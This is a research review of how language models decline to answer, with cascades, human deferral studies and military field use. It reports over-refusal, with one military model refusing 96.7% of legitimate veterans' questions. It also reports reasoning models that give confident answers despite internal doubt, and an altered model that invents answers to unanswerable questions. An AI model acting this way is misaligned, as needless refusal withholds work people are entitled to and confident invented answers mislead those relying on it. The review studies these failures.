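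A reply that declines to answer can still mislead. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies and found false statements about related subjects in 11 of them.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models aren't reliably better at declining questions they shouldn't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined almost the same share of those questions on average.

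Jung and Gonen's more recent results include smaller models. The table gives the simple average of their error rates for two kinds of invented item and four kinds of question.

| Model | Treated the invented item as real |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% |

In the Qwen family, errors fell steadily as models grew to 14 billion parameters, about the largest size a laptop can hold, and then rose. Kirichenko and colleagues compared only Llama models with at least 8 billion parameters, so they could not have seen an improvement below that size. These averages don't show how often each model also declined questions about real things.

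Training a model to reason at length before it answers can make it worse at declining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. They often made up a missing detail, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to decline unsolvable problems.

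The rewards used in training may be part of the reason. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of its training, and abstention got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. That fits Kalai and colleagues' argument.

The effect of longer reasoning on abstention is less clear. Kirichenko and colleagues found that letting models reason longer generally made them worse at abstaining. In PhantomBench, however, GPT-OSS-20B accepted about 49% of invented items at its low reasoning setting and 36% at its medium one. Those figures exclude replies that never reached a final answer, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of space while still reasoning.

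### Trained abstention against a threshold

A confidence threshold applied by outside software is a simpler alternative to training a model to decline. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues compared the two at equal coverage, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

TruthRL is trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It made fewer errors than the same model did before training with a threshold applied. This may be because it correctly answers some questions the original model got wrong, or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold.

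Zhang and colleagues separated the two by comparing results on each question before and after training. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% when software withheld answers using semantic entropy and 59.5% when it used token probabilities. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good confidence score at choosing what to decline, and its advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

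That suggests training the model only to answer correctly and using a threshold to decide when to decline. The researchers tried this with a probe. The table gives average error rates among the answers shown. R-Tuning trains a model on examples labelled "I don't know", and UCPO is another form of reinforcement learning.

| Method of training to abstain | Trained to abstain | Threshold on the original model | Trained for accuracy, then a threshold |
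|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Training for accuracy and then applying a threshold had the lowest average error in all three comparisons. Its lead over TruthRL is the least secure. That lead averaged 1.5 points across three versions of TruthRL, but all of it came from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model. TruthRL was better by 0.3 points on the other two models.

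The threshold has a clearer advantage for a patrol, which needs a stricter model when an analyst is available. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, and in eight of nine cases the share of questions it answered varied by less than five points across the three rewards. With a reward of 0, Qwen2.5 7B answered 72.7% of one set of trivia questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. Under the patrol's assumed losses, this would give a total loss of 454 per hundred questions with the link down, compared with 800 for declining everything. With the link up, the loss would be 263, compared with 100 for sending every question to the analyst. Software could add a threshold to make the trained model stricter, but it could not recover the answers the model has learned to withhold.

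Accuracy training can also damage the confidence scores that the threshold relies on. In Llama 3.1 8B, token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking answers. A probe refitted after training degraded less, but refitting requires a new set of graded answers from the trained model.

### When the software forces a format

A model that would decline in free text may stop declining when software restricts its reply. This matters if the laptop's model has to choose between tools, such as a manual search, a parts list and a fuel calculator, because developers often limit the reply to the tools' names so that other software can always read it.

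Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each question came with a list of ten tools. One version of the list included the right tool, and another had no suitable tool, so the right reply was "None". The models either replied freely or could choose only from the ten names and "None". These are the results for 200 questions in English.

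| Model | Correctly declined, free reply | Correctly declined, forced reply | Right tool, free reply | Right tool, forced reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

The restriction made every model better at picking a tool and worse at declining, even though "None" was always an option. The changes in scores are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the prompts for questions without a suitable tool included two examples answered "None". The 4-billion-parameter model got much better at picking tools mostly because its reply was cut off after one line. Its unrestricted replies probably mentioned several tools, which the scoring counted as wrong.

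Lee therefore ran a third condition, which cut the reply off after one line but left the wording free. For the smallest model in Korean, cutting the reply short lowered correct declining by 20 points, and adding the list of permitted names raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free and forced replies would have shown almost no effect. Across all the tests, the list turned 698 wrong replies into correct refusals to pick a tool, 545 of which had previously contained no readable answer. In most of these cases, then, the list made the reply readable, which is not evidence of better judgment.

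If using a wrong tool and refusing needlessly do equal harm, forcing the format is worthwhile for the 0.6-billion-parameter model only when fewer than about 37% of questions have no suitable tool. The limit is about 30% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 87% for the largest. These limits should be lower for a patrol if a wrong tool does more harm than a needless refusal. For example, a parts list for the wrong truck can return a plausible part number.

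## What happens to the questions a disconnected model declines?

Declining a question is useful only if what happens next is better than the model's answer would have been. When the link is down, whoever is in the truck answers the patrol's question, a rule written in advance applies, or the question waits in a queue.

### What the link is worth

A cascade is a chain of models in which a small model answers first and sends the questions it is unsure about to a larger one. *Gatekeeper* (2025) gives an example in which the small model needs a fifth of the large one's computing power. If the small model sends on every question, the system is as accurate as the large model but uses 1.2 times as much computing, because both models run. If it sends on none, the system uses 0.2 times as much and is only as accurate as the small model. Sending on only the questions the small model would have got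 right uses extra computing without improving accuracy.

Passing on a question helps only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore trains a separate model to predict this combination, instead of relying on the small model's doubt alone. Passing on a question can also do harm if only the small model would have got it right. Over all the questions passed on,

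net gain = questions only the large model gets right − questions only the small model gets right

Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, measured the gain from consulting a larger model for models that do tasks by calling software tools. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters proposes each action. A small classifier, the gate, estimates the chance that the action is wrong from signals such as token probabilities, agreement among repeated proposals and missing required details. Doubtful actions go to a 7-billion-parameter model. The single-step test had 52 tasks, and the multi-step test had 100, with about four actions each.

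| How the system chose what to pass on | Passed on, single-step | Tasks completed, single-step | Actions passed on, multi-step | Tasks completed, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing passed on | 0% | 67.3% | 0% | 48% |
| At random | 33.8% | 75.4% | 30% | 60% |
| One decision for the whole task | 42.3% | 73.1% | 30% | 57% |
| Agreement among samples | 38.5% | 82.7% | 38% | 66% |
| The gate | 30.8% | 82.7% | 30% | 69% |
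| Everything passed on | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 82% |

In the single-step test, the gate sent 16 tasks to the larger model, and the system completed eight more tasks than the small model did alone. This is one extra success for every two tasks sent, compared with one for every four when the larger model did everything. A local substitute for the link would have to match the one-in-two rate. The gate sent an average of 135 tokens per task over the link, compared with 475 when everything went to the larger model, which matters if the link carries little data.

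In the multi-step test, the gate completed 21 more tasks than the small model alone, with a 95% interval of 11 to 31. It completed nine more than random choice, but that interval, −0.6 to 18.8, includes zero, so it is less certain that choosing the right actions made a difference.

However, the larger model in this study would fit on the patrol's laptop. Even a 3-billion-parameter model completed 88.5% of the single-step tasks without help, more than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did with help. The patrol should therefore choose the largest model that fits before considering where that model could get help. The performance gap between that model and one in a data centre may be wider than the gap between the models in this study, but Younesi did not measure it.

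The gain also depends on which model receives the question. Mudgal found that a 360-million-parameter model gained 3 percentage points on average when it passed uncertain questions to a 1.7-billion-parameter model from its own family, and 26 points when it passed them to a better model from another family. But the tests were small. On one set, the small model's accuracy without help was 15% in one comparison and 35% in the other, so only large differences between helpers are informative.

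### A soldier in place of the analyst

In learning to defer, a system learns from people's past answers as well as the model's, so that it hands over the questions a person is more likely to get right. If asking costs nothing and everyone's errors do equal harm, the rule for each question is

hand over if P(person right) > P(model right)

A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly should defer to an analyst who would be right 90% of the time, but not to a driver who would be right 60% of the time.

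The patrol's 60% threshold with the link down follows the same rule. The loss of 8 assumed for guessing is the average loss for a person who is right 60% of the time, since a wrong answer loses 20 and 40% of 20 is 8. If a mechanic in the next vehicle would be right 75% of the time, the loss falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 75%. A system that learned from analysts' answers would therefore hand over too many questions when only the driver is left to answer them.

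Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a simple deferral system for photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal, and photographs with scores between two limits go to a person. They set the limits so that about 1% of photographs would go to a person. In past records, individual volunteers classified 96.1% of photographs correctly, and the model classified 97.2% correctly. The model was right on only 57.7% of the photographs it handed over.

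They then asked 198 people to judge 80 of these difficult photographs each, half of which the model had misclassified. Participants saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction and some with both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note, perhaps because the note led them to look harder.

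Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the prediction was wrong and appeared without the note, participants were right only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A laptop that declines a question should therefore show that it has declined and hide its best guess, at least until someone has tested with soldiers whether showing the guess helps.

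Even with the best message, people added only about 12 right answers per 100 photographs to the model's 50. That is less than a quarter of the gain per question that Younesi's gate achieved, although the tasks are very different. One reason is that people and the model tended to get the same photographs wrong. Without seeing a prediction, participants were correct on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. An army that wants to know how well its soldiers can replace an analyst should therefore test them on questions the model declines, because their accuracy on ordinary questions would overstate how well they do on these.

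Declining part of a question can also change how people decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones.

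These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or deferred.

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Gave an unneeded treatment | Missed a needed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The first two rows show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed far more needed treatments than without AI. Some may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed that it did not mean this.

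The rise in missed treatments is better established than the benefit of deferring, because Jabbour and colleagues compared each group with the cases without AI but did not compare the groups with each other. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

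### What users make of the model's doubt

If the laptop answers with a warning instead of declining, the soldier has to judge the answer, and people do this poorly from text alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. With the models' usual explanations, participants' estimates of whether an answer was right had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence in the same answers. Longer explanations made people trust the answers more but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

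People did lower their estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure." When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. A small model's own statements of confidence are unreliable, so the software should choose this wording based on a recalibrated internal score.

However, better warnings did not improve participants' decisions. On multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. A soldier who learns that an answer is doubtful is in the same position unless they have a manual, a mechanic or a safe rule to turn to.

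Users also dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies, which were correct answers, false answers or refusals. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. An army that chose its model by soldiers' satisfaction might therefore pick one that guesses rather than declines.

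When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to rule out chance. A patrol's model could decline far more often. With the link down, Mariya's Qwen model would decline about 11 questions in 18 at its best threshold.

Nahar and colleagues found that people did not think a model's answers were more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that whether abstaining makes people accept more advice depends on the user. Participants made personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. Those who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice when it sometimes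 abstained, while other participants tended to accept less. The AI abstained at random and its advice was equally good in both conditions, so better advice cannot explain the difference. If soldiers react in the same way, an experienced mechanic might listen more to a model that sometimes declines, and a new driver might listen less.

Having an AI to consult can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants declined to answer 36% of the time when they could not ask an AI, and the option to ask one reduced this sharply. In another experiment, access to AI advice cut the rate from 17% to nearly zero. A soldier who is used to getting answers from the laptop may therefore guess when it declines to answer.

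Practice may help. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence scores with repeated experience. In their model of this learning, after each trial users adjust both their general trust in the AI and how strongly they react to its stated confidence. To learn this way, users need to know which answers were right, and a patrol often never finds out. Soldiers would have to practise at the base, using questions with known answers and the same quantized model they will take with them.

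### Probability and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem when they write for commanders who cannot check their sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, gives analysts a fixed scale for stating how likely an event is.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
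| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates confidence from likelihood and defines it as how good the basis for the judgment is. An analyst may have high confidence that an event has a roughly even chance of happening, or low confidence that it is very likely. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

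In these terms, a language model's confidence score is a likelihood, and the soldier can't tell from it how much evidence supports it. Suppose the laptop gives two answers a recalibrated score of 70%. One score is based on 500 marked questions about this truck. The model got 350 of them right, so the true rate is probably between 66% and 74%. The other is based on only 20 questions. The model got 14 right, and the true rate could be between 46% and 88%.

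The laptop could report the likelihood and the confidence in that estimate separately: "The truck can very likely go another forty kilometres. Confidence in this is low, because the only manual on this laptop is for the older version." The software can write the second sentence from facts it already has, such as which manual it searched and how many test questions resembled this one.

The terms are too coarse to replace a threshold, though. "Likely" covers 55 to 80%, so a "likely" answer could fall on either side of the 60% threshold the patrol uses when the link is down. "Almost certain" does start exactly at 95%, the threshold when the link is up.

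### A fallback for each task

Holding a question until the link returns works only if the decision can wait. If the link has a probability r of returning in time and the delay does no other harm, the patrol's expected loss from holding the question is

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 8

With an even chance, this comes to 4.5, and the threshold for showing an answer is 77.5%, halfway between the 60% for no link and the 95% for a working one. A laptop that can estimate when the link will return could adjust its threshold accordingly.

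Vehicle maintenance questions can often wait. One about a worn part, for example, can stay in the queue overnight. But a patrol with a hot engine needs a fixed rule from the correct manual, such as stopping when the coolant temperature passes a stated limit. Following the rule protects the engine, though it may stop the truck for an hour when it could safely have kept driving. A nearby mechanic is better still, particularly for faults that no rule covers.

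A conversation at a checkpoint has to be translated immediately, unlike captured documents. If the model declines to translate a sentence, the soldier can simplify the wording, which may be the problem, or use a list of phrases that a linguist checked beforehand. The other speaker can also confirm the meaning by answering a yes-or-no question or pointing. The patrol may have nobody who can judge the translation, so a fluent mistake is hard to catch. Declining is also risky, because a driver who doesn't understand an order to stop may keep going.

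Casualty care can rarely wait for a network connection. Killcommons's *Edge-Enabled Multimodal Clinical Workflows Under DIL Operational Constraints* describes a company's system for military medicine where connections are down, intermittent or slow. The paper lists first aid in combat as disconnected and forward surgery as intermittently connected. The system's local models keep working without a connection, while less urgent data transfers wait in a queue.

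The person present is then a medic, and the best support is probably a fixed treatment protocol. Given the missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, software that declines to judge a condition should tell the medic to check for it instead of just omitting it from the findings. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that wording. The medic also needs to know whether a declined question will reach a doctor. In Killcommons' design, the screen looks the same whether the link is up or down, which keeps the system simple to use but could prevent the medic from knowing.

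When a model declines to identify a target, the safest default is a fixed rule that the person or vehicle stays unidentified. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires combatants to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Declining is still risky, because an unidentified vehicle may be about to attack, and a soldier who waits for the link to return may act too late. The people present therefore have to decide based on what they can see and their rules of engagement.

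Also showing people the model's doubtful label could make things worse. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people followed the model's prediction more often when they were unsure themselves. A wrong label can have fatal consequences. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

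### What military tests have measured

This section's evidence about people comes from online participants and hospital clinicians, not soldiers in combat. Military tests of language models have mostly measured other things.

*EdgeRunner 20B* compares its military model with OpenAI's GPT-5 on four sets of questions: 180 on combat arms, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. Another language model marked the answers. At the medium reasoning setting, the differences on the first three sets could be due to chance, and EdgeRunner made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 on the general set. At the high setting, EdgeRunner did significantly worse on the medic questions, making about 1.7 times as many errors as GPT-5.

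The main results include no score for calibration or abstention. They also give only relative errors, because the developers keep the absolute scores private. A buyer can learn that the model is about as accurate as GPT-5, but not whether it gets 5% or 40% of medic questions wrong, and so can't tell how many wrong answers a confidence threshold would have to filter out. A reply of "I don't know" would presumably score zero, as on most civilian tests.

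The same company then tested 31 public models and three military ones for *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). US Army veterans wrote the 221 test questions, choosing realistic ones that a model might classify as unsafe. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of them and answered 3.0%. After the researchers altered it to refuse less, it answered 69.5%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. For versions that answered about 93% of the questions, scores on those tasks fell by 14% or more in the worst cases.

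FitzGerald and colleagues counted abstentions, in which a model declined for lack of knowledge, separately from refusals, in which it declined on safety grounds. EdgeRunner never abstained on the veterans' questions, before or after the change. That need not be a fault, since those questions have answers. Another set of 1,047 computer-generated questions is a better test of abstention, because many contain invented terms or lack a necessary detail. One asks about the defences of "the carrier" without saying which ship.

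| Model, on the computer-generated questions | Answered | Said it lacked the knowledge | Refused for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B | 4.3% | 0.1% | 95.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, altered to refuse less | 76.0% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.4% | 1.1% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 0.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.9% | 12.1% | 42.8% |

The altered model answered three-quarters of these questions and never said it lacked the knowledge, so it probably answered some that have no answer. The original model's near-zero rate is hard to interpret because it refused almost everything for safety, leaving few responses that could show whether it would have noticed a missing detail. The paper does not report how many of the questions are unanswerable and leaves the analysis to future work.

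It also reports no calibration score before or after the change. An army that removes refusals from a model should therefore retest the model's confidence scores and thresholds, as it would after quantization, and check that the model still declines questions it cannot answer. A needless refusal deprives a patrol of an answer, but an invented answer about a ship's defences could be much worse.

Other military trials measure speed or continuity. Jaimes and Mendez (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tactical Network Troubleshooting*, gave teams a language model and the correct settings for a US Marine Corps communications network. Teams with the model set up the network in half the time unaided teams needed. But the model ran on NIPRGPT, a chatbot on the military's unclassified network, so a unit that had lost all its links could not have used it to restore them. Killcommons plans to measure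 how long clinical work takes, which functions survive a broken link and how well data transfers recover, but not calibration or abstention.

Adding such measures would take little extra work. The four EdgeRunner test sets contain 5,768 questions with reference answers. If the software saved the token probabilities with each answer, the developers could calculate an AUROC and draw a risk-coverage curve from the same test run. Finding out what soldiers do with the declined questions would take a separate trial with the link switched off.
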